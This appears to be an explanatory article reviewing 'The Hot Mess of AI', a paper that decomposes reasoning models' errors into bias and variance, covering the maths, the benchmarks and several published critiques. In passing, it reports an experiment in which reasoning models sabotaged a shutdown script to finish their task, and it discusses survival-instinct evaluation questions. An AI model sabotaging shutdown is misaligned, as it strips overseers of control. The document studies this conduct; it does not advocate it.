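# Random and systematic error in language models as reasoning lengthens and tasks get harder

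## What does it mean to say that a model's errors are mostly random?

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. If the correct answer is A, a model that answers B on every attempt makes a systematic error, while a model that answers A, then C, then B, then A again makes errors that are at least partly random. Statisticians have long divided the error of predictive models into a systematic part, called *bias*, and a random part, called *variance*. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applied this division to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It reported that variance makes up a growing share of the error as models reason longer and take more actions, and that larger models become more consistent on easy questions but not on hard ones.

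The question comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the paper. A well-known worry about advanced AI is that a very capable system will pursue a single goal relentlessly, so that even a small mistake in the goal ends in disaster. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that such a system would be so relentless. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and offered a small survey of fellow scientists' judgements as support. In a footnote, he put the idea in statistical terms. People who hold the usual view assume that bias will dominate when a superintelligent system does something unwanted, but he expected variance to dominate.

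Hägele and colleagues first called the random share of a model's error "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic accused them of switching between this technical meaning and the ordinary one. A co-author agreed in the comments that "coherence" had confused readers, since it also suggests things the team had not studied, such as how few errors a model makes, and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein added that the team had edited its blog post to make clear that the measure covers only variance's contribution to the error, not the total amount of error or how similar the successful attempts are. The team now uses "error-incoherence", including in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. *Variance share* is a plainer name for the same number.

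### Why one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token joins the text, and the next set of probabilities depends on it. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any point, and a different word early on may lead to a different final answer.

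Users can adjust how random the draws are. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether. For Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, Hägele and colleagues used the recommended settings, including a temperature of 0.6. These settings limited draws to the 20 most likely tokens and, among those, to the most likely ones that together hold 95% of the probability.

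The prompt is another source of difference. Researchers often use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few example questions with answers before the real question to show the model what kind of reply they want. Choosing different examples changes the probabilities throughout the reply, even when the real question stays the same.

Reasoning models add a long stretch of text in which all this can happen. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to write out their working, such as trial calculations and rejected options, before they answer. The number of tokens in that working, called reasoning tokens, is the *reasoning length*. Hägele and colleagues measured it by counting output tokens. On a multiple-choice question, nearly all of the output is reasoning, because the answer may be a single letter.

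A *reasoning budget* is the user's setting for how much a model should reason. OpenAI's o-series models offer low, medium and high settings. Anthropic's models take a number of tokens, and the experiments used values from 1,024 to about 16,000. Neither company has published how its budgets work internally. A budget doesn't fix the exact length of the reasoning, so a model asked the same question ten times at the same setting will produce some chains that are longer than others. This natural variation in length and a change of budget are associated with different changes in the variance share.

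### Splitting the error in two

Take one fixed model and one question with a known correct answer, and let the model try the question many times. Each independent attempt is a *sample*. Averaging the samples gives the model's average answer. Bias is the part of the error that this average answer makes, and variance is the part that comes from the samples scattering around it. With a suitable way of measuring error, the two add up exactly:

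$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{variance share} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

The variance share ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the model gives the same answer every time, so any error it makes is the same each time. At 1, the average answer is correct, and all of the error comes from samples that differ from that average.

"Bias" in this sense does not imply prejudice or intention. A model that lacks a fact and always makes the same wrong guess has the same bias as a model that steers towards the wrong answer on purpose. In the LessWrong post, the critic pointed out that a broken model that prints the same answer for every input counts as extremely coherent by this measure, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed. A low variance share therefore shows that the errors repeat, but not why they repeat.

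We can't average the letters A, B and C, so we write each answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option. On a question with four options, a plain answer of B becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and a hedged answer might be (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). We write the correct answer the same way, so if it is A, it becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). We can average these lists in more than one way, and each kind of average goes with its own way of scoring error.

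### The Brier decomposition

The Brier score of a sample is the squared distance between its list of probabilities and the correct list. Its decomposition uses the ordinary mean as the average answer:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c}(y_c-f_c)^2\Big]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\sum_c (y_c-m_c)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c (m_c-f_c)^2\Big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $c$ runs over the answer options, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The probability that one sample gives to option $c$ is $f_c$, and $m_c$ is the mean of $f_c$ over the samples. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the samples. The equation holds exactly because deviations from a mean average to zero, so the cross-terms vanish when the squares are expanded.

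An example with ten samples per question shows the arithmetic. The correct answer is A both times.

On question 1, the model answers A five times and B five times. A correct sample has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of $(1-0)^2+(0-1)^2=2$, so the average error is 1.0. The squared bias is the squared distance between the mean answer, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the correct list, which is $0.25+0.25=0.5$. Every sample also lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the mean, so the variance is 0.5 and the variance share is 0.5.

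On question 2 the model answers A once and B nine times. The average error is $0.9\times 2=1.8$. The mean answer is (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), and the squared bias is $0.81+0.81=1.62$. The squared distance from the mean is 0.02 for each B sample and 1.62 for the A sample, so the variance is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times1.62=0.18$. The variance share is 0.1, so although the model is wrong more often here, its errors are far more predictable.

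To get one number for a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors:

$$\text{variance share of a set}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. For the two questions above this is $(0.5+0.18)/(1.0+1.8)=0.68/2.8$, or about 0.24. Averaging the two separate shares would have given 0.30. The results differ because the rule weights each question by the size of its error: question 2, with the larger error, pulls the joint figure towards its own low share. A question that the model gets right every time adds nothing to either sum.

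The variance share of a model's error can rise while the total error falls. Suppose three models each answer the same question ten times, and the correct answer is A. The first model answers A once and B nine times, so its error is 1.8 and its variance share is 0.1. The second answers A five times and B five times, which lowers the error to 1.0 and raises the share to 0.5. The third answers A nine times and B once. Its error is only 0.2, of which 0.18 is variance, so its share is 0.9. The variance itself fell from 0.5 to 0.18 between the second and third models, but its share rose because the bias shrank faster.

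Hägele and colleagues write on their blog that they care primarily about what the errors look like and less about how often they occur, and they use a ratio to keep the two apart. But a model can then be "more incoherent" in their sense and still be better in every respect. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) also argue that the way the ratio is calculated could by itself produce the published trend with model size.

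A model that divides its probability between two options has less variance than one that switches between them. If it writes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in all ten samples, its Brier error is 0.5, all of it bias, because the samples never differ. If it picks A in half the samples and B in the other half, the mean answer is the same but the error doubles, and the extra 0.5 is variance. Hägele and colleagues had this in mind when they asked the commercial models for a probability on each option. Those models could then express doubt without changing their answers, which gave them a chance to lower the share of their error due to variance.

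### The KL decomposition

For their main multiple-choice results Hägele and colleagues used a different score, the log-loss (also called cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a sample gives to the correct answer. A confident correct answer costs nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The decomposition is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_c y_c\log f_c\Big]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,g)}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

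with $y$, $f$ and $\mathbb{E}$ as before. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the decomposition its name. For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$ it equals $\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, which is 0 when the lists agree and grows as they part. Although the first term on the right carries the label "bias²", nobody squares anything to get it; the label only keeps the formula in line with the general one.

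The average answer $g$ is a normalised geometric mean. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each option's probability in every sample, averages those logarithms, turns the result back into a probability, and rescales so that the options sum to 1:

$$g_c=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log f_c]\big)$$

where $Z$ is the sum over all options before rescaling. A little algebra shows that the variance term is simply $-\log Z$. When all samples are identical, $Z$ is 1 and the variance is 0.

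A single sample that gives an option a probability of exactly 0 would make that option's geometric mean 0, regardless of the other samples, and the log-loss of a wrong one-letter answer would be infinite. Hägele and colleagues therefore add $10^{-12}$ to every probability before taking logarithms, and rescale. The natural logarithm of $10^{-12}$ is about −27.6, so every wrong one-letter answer has a log-loss of about 27.6.

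On the same twenty samples as above, with four options per question, the two decompositions give these values:

| | Question 1 (5 A, 5 B) | Question 2 (1 A, 9 B) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier error | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Brier bias² | 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.12 |
| Brier variance | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Brier variance share | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| KL error | 13.8 | 24.9 | 38.7 |
| KL bias² | 0.7 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
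| KL variance | 13.1 | 2.8 | 15.9 |
| KL variance share | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

The two decompositions nearly agree on question 2 but disagree sharply on question 1. On question 1, the geometric mean is an even split between A and B. That split has a loss of only $\log 2\approx0.7$, while each of the five wrong samples has a loss of 27.6, so almost all of the error falls in the variance term. A variance share of 0.4 in one decomposition therefore can't be used to estimate the share in the other, and only comparisons within a single decomposition mean much.

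Hägele and colleagues report that both give the same qualitative picture on their data. They also tried a third scheme, which counts each answer as right or wrong. Its average answer is the plurality answer, the one the model gives most often. The bias on any question is either 0 or 1, and the variance is how often a sample departs from the plurality answer. When the plurality answer is wrong, the error rate is the bias minus the variance, because a departure may land on the correct answer. On question 2, for example, the error rate is $1-0.1=0.9$. Because the variance is added on some questions and subtracted on others, bias and variance no longer add up to the error over a whole set, so the team computed no variance share for this scheme.

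### How this differs from the textbook use

Textbooks usually introduce bias and variance for a model that gives one fixed output for each input, such as a fitted curve. The randomness then comes from training, and variance measures how much the prediction for the same input would differ across many models retrained on fresh data or from different random starting points. On the benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and varied only the worked examples and the random draws.

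Measuring variance across one model's repeated answers, rather than across training runs, changes how some errors are classified. Suppose a model always gives the wrong date because of an accident in its training run, and a second run of the same recipe would have produced a model that gets the date right. The textbook definition counts this error as variance because it differs between trained models, while Hägele and colleagues count it as bias because their one model repeats it on every attempt. The familiar trade-off, in which more flexible models have less bias and more variance, does not automatically carry over, because it describes how training data shapes a model and their measure is taken after training. Their version can be computed by anyone who can question a commercial system repeatedly, whereas the classical figure would require retraining the system many times, which is impractical.

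The textbook formula also has a third term, for noise in the correct answers. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero, which amounts to assuming that the answer key is right. Where the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer will look biased.

### The models, the benchmarks and the samples

Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, under a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, using reasoning models that were current at the time. Three are commercial: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with its reasoning switched on, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The fourth is the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its members share an architecture and a reasoning mode, so they are convenient for comparing small models with large ones.

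The four benchmarks used to test these models all have well-defined correct outcomes, which are necessary because bias is measured against a target. GPQA is a set of difficult graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. MMLU is a broader multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from which the team took 100 questions per category, 5,700 in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software tasks in which a model works as an agent, using tools to fix a reported problem in real code. Model-Written Evals tests what a model reports about its own inclinations, such as whether it would resist being shut down or accept a change to its training objective. The target there is the answer with the desired safety property.

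Unless they note otherwise, the team drew at least 30 samples per question, which they found was enough for stable estimates. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples come from ten random sets of worked examples, with three samples each. The variance on those two benchmarks therefore includes both sensitivity to the examples in the prompt and randomness in sampling. On Model-Written Evals, the team repeated the same prompt 30 times, so the variance comes only from sampling. A high variance share on GPQA could therefore come from a model that answers consistently under any one prompt but changes its answers when the examples change.

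The answer format differed too. In the main results, the commercial models gave a probability for each option. Graham and colleagues note that in the comparisons of model size, each sample from the open-weight models was a single letter. Hägele and colleagues also ran the commercial models in the ordinary one-letter format and saw the same qualitative behaviour.

The same calculation works for software tasks, which have no answer options. Each attempt at a SWE-bench task yields a list with a one for each unit test (a small program that checks one behaviour of the code) that the model's fix passes and a zero for each it fails. The error is the average squared distance from a list of all ones, and it splits into bias and variance as the Brier score does. The team also ran the Model-Written Evals questions without answer options, so that the model replied in its own words. They turned each reply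 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how widely the 30 embeddings spread around their mean. This gives a variance but no variance share, because there is no target to measure bias against.

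## Are errors more random on the questions that models reason about longest?

In their first experiment, Hägele and colleagues compared questions by how long each model reasoned about them. For each model, they averaged the number of tokens it wrote on each question over the samples. They sorted the questions from the lowest average to the highest, split them into groups of equal size, and computed the variance share for each group. If reasoning length were unrelated to the kind of error a model makes, the share would be about the same in every group.

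Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rose with reasoning length on both GPQA and Model-Written Evals. They saw a similar rise on coding tasks when they measured length in actions instead of tokens. On their blog, they call the dominance of variance on long tasks their most robust finding.

### The results on GPQA

On GPQA, the share of error due to variance rises with reasoning length for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The steepness of the rise and the range of lengths both differ between model families, so a token count that is high for one family may be ordinary for another. The results are published as curves without a table of values, so the families can be compared by direction and steepness but not by exact shares.

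Hägele and colleagues also plotted bias and variance separately, and both increase with reasoning length. Variance increases faster, so random error accounts for more of the deterioration on the questions that models reason about longest. Its share of the error therefore isn't rising simply because bias falls, as in the earlier example of three models, where the most accurate one had the highest share. The pattern is the same in the KL and Brier decompositions. It also appears when answers are counted as right or wrong, although no share exists under that scheme.

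To find out how many samples such estimates need, the team drew 100 samples per question from o3-mini at its medium budget and repeatedly recalculated the results from random subsets. The averages over all of GPQA settled at around 30 samples, but the values for individual questions did not necessarily settle, because rare answers keep appearing as more samples are drawn. The share for a group of questions should be steadier than for a single question and noisier than for the whole benchmark, so a small bump in one of the curves probably means little.

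The raw answers vary a good deal too. In the one-letter format, the team counted how many GPQA questions got more than one answer when they resampled the same prompt, and how many got a different majority answer when they swapped the worked examples. They describe the affected portion as large. But it is easy to read too much into the resampling count, because it treats a question with 29 identical answers and one different answer the same as an even split, and it can only rise with more samples.

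### Qwen3 and the regression on length and size

The Qwen3 models give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in size. On GPQA, small and large models have almost the same variance share at a given reasoning length, and the share rises at almost the same rate, even though the larger models are more accurate. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the trend, that the share depends only on how often a model is wrong, because models with different accuracies should then have had different shares.

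The team then asked whether length or size was the better predictor. They fitted a log-log regression to the groups of questions, which in its usual form is

$$\log(\text{variance share}) = a + b\,\log(\text{reasoning length}) + c\,\log(\text{model size}).$$

The coefficient $b$ is roughly the percentage change in the share when length increases by 1% and size stays the same, and $c$ is the percentage change when size increases by 1% and length stays the same. On both GPQA and MMLU, the fitted share changed much more steeply with length than with size. The larger Qwen3 models reasoned for about as long as the others, which makes it easier to estimate the two coefficients separately.

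Hägele and colleagues say that length has a stronger "influence" on the variance share than model size does, but the regression can't establish influence. Each data point is a group of questions, with length averaged over the group. The coefficient on length therefore also reflects anything else that distinguishes questions with long reasoning from those with short reasoning, including difficulty. A safer reading is that the choice of question predicts the variance share better than the choice of Qwen3 model does. This reading doesn't cover how the share changes with model size on a fixed set of questions, which differs between easy and hard questions.

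### Why the two answer formats matter

As in the earlier example, a model that is split between two options has more variance when it must write a single letter than when it can divide its probability between them. Such splits should be more common on harder questions, so the rise in the variance share could come from the answer format even if reasoning adds no randomness.

The probability format let the commercial models spread probability over several answers instead of choosing one letter. The random share of their error still rose with reasoning length, as it had in the one-letter format. So the models' stated probabilities varied more between samples, relative to the total error, on questions with longer reasoning.

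The check is informative only if the models gave probabilities as instructed and did not always put all their probability on one option. Format failures were rare. Of 17,920 replies at each budget, o3-mini had none, Sonnet 4 had at most eight, and o4-mini had the most, with 327 (1.8%) at its medium budget. The models also spread their probability across options at least some of the time. Their measured accuracy was lower in the probability format than in the one-letter format, and the team attribute the gap to the probability placed on options other than the first choice.

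The share rises in both formats even though they weigh mistakes very differently, which also makes the trend less likely to be an accident of the scoring. In the KL decomposition, a wrong letter has a log-loss of about 27.6, while a wrong answer that still leaves 10% probability on the correct option has a log-loss of only 2.3.

The team used the probability format only with the commercial models, so this check doesn't cover the near-identical Qwen3 curves, which are based on single-letter answers. The team also describes the agreement between formats as qualitative, so the rise could be steeper in one format than in the other.

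The blog's stronger wording, that errors on long tasks are "variance dominated", is harder to support. It is a claim about how large variance's share of the error is, whereas the curves are consistent about the direction in which that share changes. A model that guesses at random among four options, writing one letter each time, has an average Brier error of 1.5, of which 0.75 is bias and 0.75 is variance, so variance's share is 0.5. In the KL decomposition, the same guesses give a share of about 0.93. Whether variance "dominates" the errors of a model that is purely guessing therefore depends on which decomposition is used.

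### Safety questions with fixed options

The questions in Model-Written Evals concern a model's inclinations rather than its knowledge. The benchmark also includes questions written by humans, and the team tested the commercial models on the ones about risks from advanced AI.

The main result comes from questions about a survival instinct, such as whether the model would object to being shut down. The variance share on these questions rises with reasoning length. The evidence is weaker for the benchmark's question sets on other inclinations, because Hägele and colleagues left out the sets that showed no noticeable trend. They report this in the appendix and describe the remaining results as varied and sometimes noisy, with a rising share as the common feature.

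That common feature is partly a product of the selection. With the flat sets removed, the rest must slope in some direction, and readers cannot tell whether those were most of the benchmark or a small part of it. If the team kept every noticeable trend, whether upward or downward, the absence of falling curves still means that clear reversals were rare. But the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* states that the share grows with length across all the tasks and frontier models measured, and the omitted sets are exceptions to that.

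The paper's example transcript shows Sonnet 4 answering a question about being disconnected, with the answer switching between A and B on almost every sample. According to the caption, the team chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. It therefore illustrates high variance well but doesn't show how often a model behaves that way.

Even when a model's answers do switch, confused reasoning may have little to do with it. Graham and colleagues describe two conditions under which a perfectly coherent agent would give conflicting answers. One is ambiguity, when a question has several reasonable readings and the model adopts different ones in different samples. They cite an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that the behaviour largely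 disappeared once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over the task.

The other condition is indifference. A model without a preference must still pick an option if the question requires one, and weak cues may then decide which. Graham and colleagues give the example of a study that made models choose between saving the lives of people of different nationalities. When other researchers added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose it every time.

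A question about disconnection that offers only A and B could have either problem. An ambiguous question also gives a model more to consider, so it might produce both longer reasoning and more varied answers. Nobody has tested whether this explains the trend on Model-Written Evals, but the possibility is a reason to be more cautious there than on GPQA, where every question is supposed to have one correct answer.

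### Safety questions in the model's own words

The version without answer options gave the team no target for measuring bias, so they could report only the variance of the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each reply's meaning.

They discarded the reasoning in each reply and passed only the final answer to an OpenAI embedding model called text-embedding-3-large. With 30 embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_{30}$ for a question and their mean $\bar e$, the variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

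$$\text{embedding variance}=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{k=1}^{30}\lVert e_k-\bar e\rVert^2.$$

Here each question is a separate data point, and the team fitted a line to the logarithms of embedding variance and reasoning length. With a few exceptions, the lines slope upwards for every model, meaning that a model's final answers differed more on questions where it wrote more. The team published the plots for all the question sets this time, including the exceptions.

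This result doesn't have the selection problem, but it relies on a looser measure, the variance of the replies' embeddings. If thirty replies all accepted being shut down, each for a different reason, that variance would be substantial even though there was no safety error. It would be almost zero if they all refused in nearly the same words, although every reply would then be an error. The upward slope therefore shows that the answers become more varied, which doesn't by itself mean that errors become more random.

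Graham and colleagues provide a rough idea of how much of this variety may be only wording. They collected sets of 20 free replies to the same question and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort each set into groups that took incompatible positions. It found 1.5 groups per set on average, whereas clustering the replies by their embeddings gave 6.3. The clustering rarely missed a real disagreement, splitting 1,325 of the 1,400 sets that Claude had split. Its errors were mostly separations of compatible replies. This test used a smaller embedding model, different questions and a fixed cut-off for what counts as a cluster, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But differences in phrasing add to the embedding variance just as they add to the number of clusters.

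Another problem is that the team measures length in output tokens, which include the answer as well as the reasoning. A free-form answer may run to several sentences, so part of the slope could reflect longer answers, which leave more room for differences in content and phrasing, rather than longer reasoning.

### Reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty

Models reason longer on questions that are harder for them. On GPQA, accuracy is lower in the groups with longer reasoning, both for Qwen3 and for the commercial models in both answer formats. Hägele and colleagues accept that sorting by reasoning length also sorts by difficulty, and call the resulting link between longer reasoning and inconsistent errors "perhaps unsurprising". In other experiments, they use reasoning length as their measure of task complexity.

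GPQA's human difficulty ratings do not clearly predict how long models reason about a question, and average lengths are similar across the three hardest categories. A question's reasoning length in one model is a much better guide to its length in another, even when different companies made the models. So length reflects some feature of the question that affects language models in general and that the human ratings largely miss. One possibility is the number of steps. A question may need a dozen routine calculations that a specialist would find tedious but not hard, and a model would still spend many tokens on them.

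Difficulty can change the variance share without any contribution from length, simply by changing the mix of questions in a group. Take two invented groups of ten questions each, with ten one-letter samples per question and the Brier decomposition:

| | Short-reasoning group | Long-reasoning group |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered correctly | 8 | 0 |
| Questions with 9 correct answers and 1 wrong | 1 | 2 |
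| Questions with 5 correct answers and 5 of the same wrong letter | 0 | 5 |
| Questions always given the same wrong answer | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 43% |
| Summed bias² | 2.02 | 8.54 |
| Summed variance | 0.18 | 2.86 |
| Variance share | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Variance's share of the error triples from the easy group to the hard group, because bias and variance both grow but variance grows faster. This is the pattern in the GPQA data, yet the calculation doesn't use reasoning length. In the easy group, nearly all of the error comes from one question that the model reliably gets wrong, perhaps because it lacks a fact or because the answer key is mistaken. In the hard group, the model's answers vary on most of the questions.

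But models could in principle have been most consistently wrong on hard questions. Suppose the model had a firm misconception about each of the five questions on which its answers vary, and so gave the same wrong letter every time. The hard group would then have an accuracy of 18%, and its variance share would drop to 0.02. The GPQA results show that these models' errors are instead more random on hard questions, which would be worth knowing even if the length of the reasoning caused none of the difference.

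A second critic on LessWrong, in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, accepts the correlation but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. The critic names difficulty as the natural confound and suggests another possible explanation based on the questions, which is that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. The critic argues that if a property of the questions would produce the same data, the data support no conclusion about the models. The same questions tend to take long across models, which fits this objection well because it suggests that reasoning length depends largely on the question.

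The objection is strongest against causal claims. One explanation of the rising curves is that longer reasoning makes errors more random. Another is that hard questions cause both longer reasoning and more random errors. The comparison across questions cannot separate these explanations. For instance, it doesn't show whether a model made to stop earlier on a hard question would become more consistent or would write less but remain just as inconsistent.

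The association can help users predict what kind of error to expect, because they can observe a model's average reasoning length without knowing the correct answer. On GPQA-like questions that the model answers after little reasoning, a larger share of the expected error repeats across attempts, so asking again will often return the same mistake. More of the error varies between attempts on questions that take longer reasoning, and a few repeated samples are more likely to expose it. Testing whether longer reasoning itself contributes to this randomness requires comparing the model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question.

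## Does longer reasoning itself make errors more random?

To find out whether length itself matters, researchers have to keep the question fixed and vary only how long the model reasons about it. Hägele and colleagues compared a model's naturally shorter and longer attempts at the same question, and also tested the effect of raising the reasoning budget. Another team forced models to keep reasoning after they had tried to stop. Naturally longer attempts have a higher variance share, but raising the budget mostly lowers the share a little. Forced continuation seems to make answers more scattered.

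### Shorter and longer attempts at the same question

For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues split a model's samples at one budget into two groups, those with reasoning shorter than the question's median and those with longer reasoning. They then computed each group's variance share over the whole benchmark. Every question contributes about equally to both groups, so neither group contains harder questions than the other.

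The share was substantially higher in the longer group for both the commercial models and Qwen3, while accuracy was similar between groups. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result. This analysis is the team's main response to the concern about difficulty, and they say the trend holds when they control for difficulty.

The similar accuracy rules out one simple explanation, that models answer quickly when they are right and slowly when they are wrong. But if both groups are equally accurate, how can their errors differ? An invented question with 15 samples in each half shows one way. The correct answer is A, and the model writes one letter each time:

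| | Shorter half | Longer half |
|---|---|---|
| Samples answering A, B, C, D | 9, 6, 0, 0 | 9, 2, 2, 2 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Brier error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Brier bias² | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Brier variance | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Brier variance share | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Each half has six wrong samples out of 15, which gives an error of $0.4\times2=0.8$. In the shorter half, all six choose the same option, so the mean answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and the squared bias is $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$. In the longer half, the wrong samples are spread evenly over three options, which reduces the squared bias to $0.4^2+3\times0.133^2\approx0.21$. The rest of the error is variance, which is higher in the longer half because the model's mistakes are harder to predict there.

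The KL decomposition, by contrast, gives a share above 0.99 in both halves of this example, because the geometric mean puts almost all its weight on A whenever A is clearly the most common letter. The spread of the wrong answers matters only when the correct answer is less common. If 6 of 15 samples are correct and the other nine are all B, the KL share is 0.67, but it is almost 1 if those nine are split equally among B, C and D. So for Qwen3, which answered in single letters, the gap between the halves can't come from how wrong answers are spread on questions that the model usually gets right.

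Errors can also move between questions without changing the average accuracy. Suppose that in its shorter attempts a model always gets one question right and always gives the same wrong letter on a second. Its accuracy is 50% and its variance share is 0. If its longer attempts at each question are split evenly between the right answer and one wrong letter, accuracy is still 50%, but the Brier share is 0.5. The longer attempts are worse on the first question and better on the second. The published averages don't separate this pattern from a wider spread of wrong answers within each question. The difference would matter to a user, because in this pattern longer attempts sometimes get a question right that shorter attempts always get wrong.

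### Other differences between the halves

With 30 samples per question, each half has only about 15, so the team could form two groups but not a full curve. In their test on GPQA, averages settled at around 30 samples, so 15 is somewhat few. A variance computed around the samples' own mean is also too low on average. For independent samples and the Brier score, its expected value is 14/15 of the true variance with 15 samples and 29/30 with 30, so a true share of 0.60 would appear as 0.56 or 0.58. But this bias is the same in both halves, and noise alone would be unlikely to raise the longer half's share across several models.

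The prompts are a bigger worry, because each question's samples were generated using ten different sets of worked examples. If some sets lead a model to write more, the longer half will contain mostly samples from those sets, and a difference between the halves could come from the prompts instead of the length. A confusing set of examples, for instance, could plausibly make the reasoning longer and the answers more varied.

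Graham and colleagues provide a model for testing this. They asked 20 factual questions in three versions: one neutral, and two with an irrelevant cue, such as a remark that the user hopes the answer is yes. They sampled each version 20 times, had a language model sort the 60 replies into groups, and split the spread of the replies into two parts:

$$H(G)=I(G;V)+H(G\mid V)$$

Here $G$ is the group a reply falls into and $V$ is the version of the question. The entropy $H(G)$ is 0 when all replies fall into one group and grows as they spread over more groups. $I(G;V)$ is the part of that spread associated with the version, and $H(G\mid V)$ is the spread that remains among replies to the same version. The same calculation on each half of the GPQA samples, with the set of worked examples as $V$, would show how much of the longer half's extra spread comes from differences between prompts.

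Such estimates are rough with only three samples per set of examples. A simpler check would be to compare the shortest and longest of the three samples from each set, which would give ten short and ten long attempts per question, written under the same ten prompts. Hägele and colleagues have released their data, so this may not require new samples. A median split on Model-Written Evals would avoid the problem entirely, since all 30 samples there share one prompt, but the published splits are for GPQA and SWE-bench.

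Even with identical prompts, a model may reason longer on some attempts because it is more uncertain. For example, in one attempt at a multiple-choice physics question, the model's first calculation might match an option, so it stops. In another, it might make a slip, get a number that matches no option, start again, and eventually choose whichever option looks closest. The slip would then cause both the extra length and the erratic answer. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't remove differences in how smoothly each attempt goes.

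Some evidence suggests that long attempts often contain this kind of trouble. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared the shortest and longest reasoning that models produced on Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver works out who has which property from a list of clues. In the shortest attempts, models worked through the clues systematically. In the longest, they tested one hypothesis after another and doubted their own deductions, particularly when trying to resolve contradictions. If an earlier mistake produced the contradiction, that mistake also made the reasoning longer.

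The two halves have similar accuracy on GPQA, which is some evidence against this account, because attempts that run into trouble should end up wrong more often. But the account could still be right if the extra reasoning fixes enough of those attempts to bring accuracy back to about the same level, and the ones it doesn't fix end in scattered answers.

The LessWrong critic's other objection, aimed specifically at the median split, is that long chains may be able to justify more answer options than short ones. The invented table above shows what this would look like. A and B each take a few steps to reach, while the arguments for C and D take much longer to construct.

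The objection challenges the interpretation of the split more than the causal claim. If a longer chain gives the model more chances to arrive at C or D, then longer reasoning does make its errors more random, and the critic has explained how. Stopping the model earlier would remove some of those answers. But the causation could also run the other way. An attempt that heads towards C early on may need 3,000 tokens to get there, and sorting by length then puts such attempts in the same half. Neither case requires the model to lose track of its goal. But the explanation depends partly on the model, contrary to the critic's claim, since a better reasoner would reject a faulty argument for C however long it was.

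### Raising the reasoning budget

Changing the reasoning budget is closer to an experiment than the median split, because the researcher sets the budget before the model starts. Hägele and colleagues ran GPQA at each available setting on the three commercial models, the only ones with budget settings. Higher budgets improved accuracy. They also slightly lowered the variance share for o3-mini and o4-mini, but not for Sonnet 4. This decrease was much smaller than the gap between naturally shorter and longer attempts.

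Higher accuracy can either raise or lower the variance share, so the direction of the change is informative. In an invented example, a model answers ten questions with single letters, and its error is split using the Brier decomposition. At a low reasoning budget, it always gets four questions right, splits evenly between the right answer and one wrong letter on three, and always gives the same wrong letter on the other three. Its accuracy is 55% and the variance share is $1.5/9\approx0.17$. If a higher budget makes the model always answer one of the split questions correctly, accuracy rises to 60% and the share falls to $1/8\approx0.13$. If the higher budget instead turns one of the always-wrong questions into an even split between the right answer and one wrong letter, accuracy also rises to 60%, but the share rises to $2/8=0.25$.

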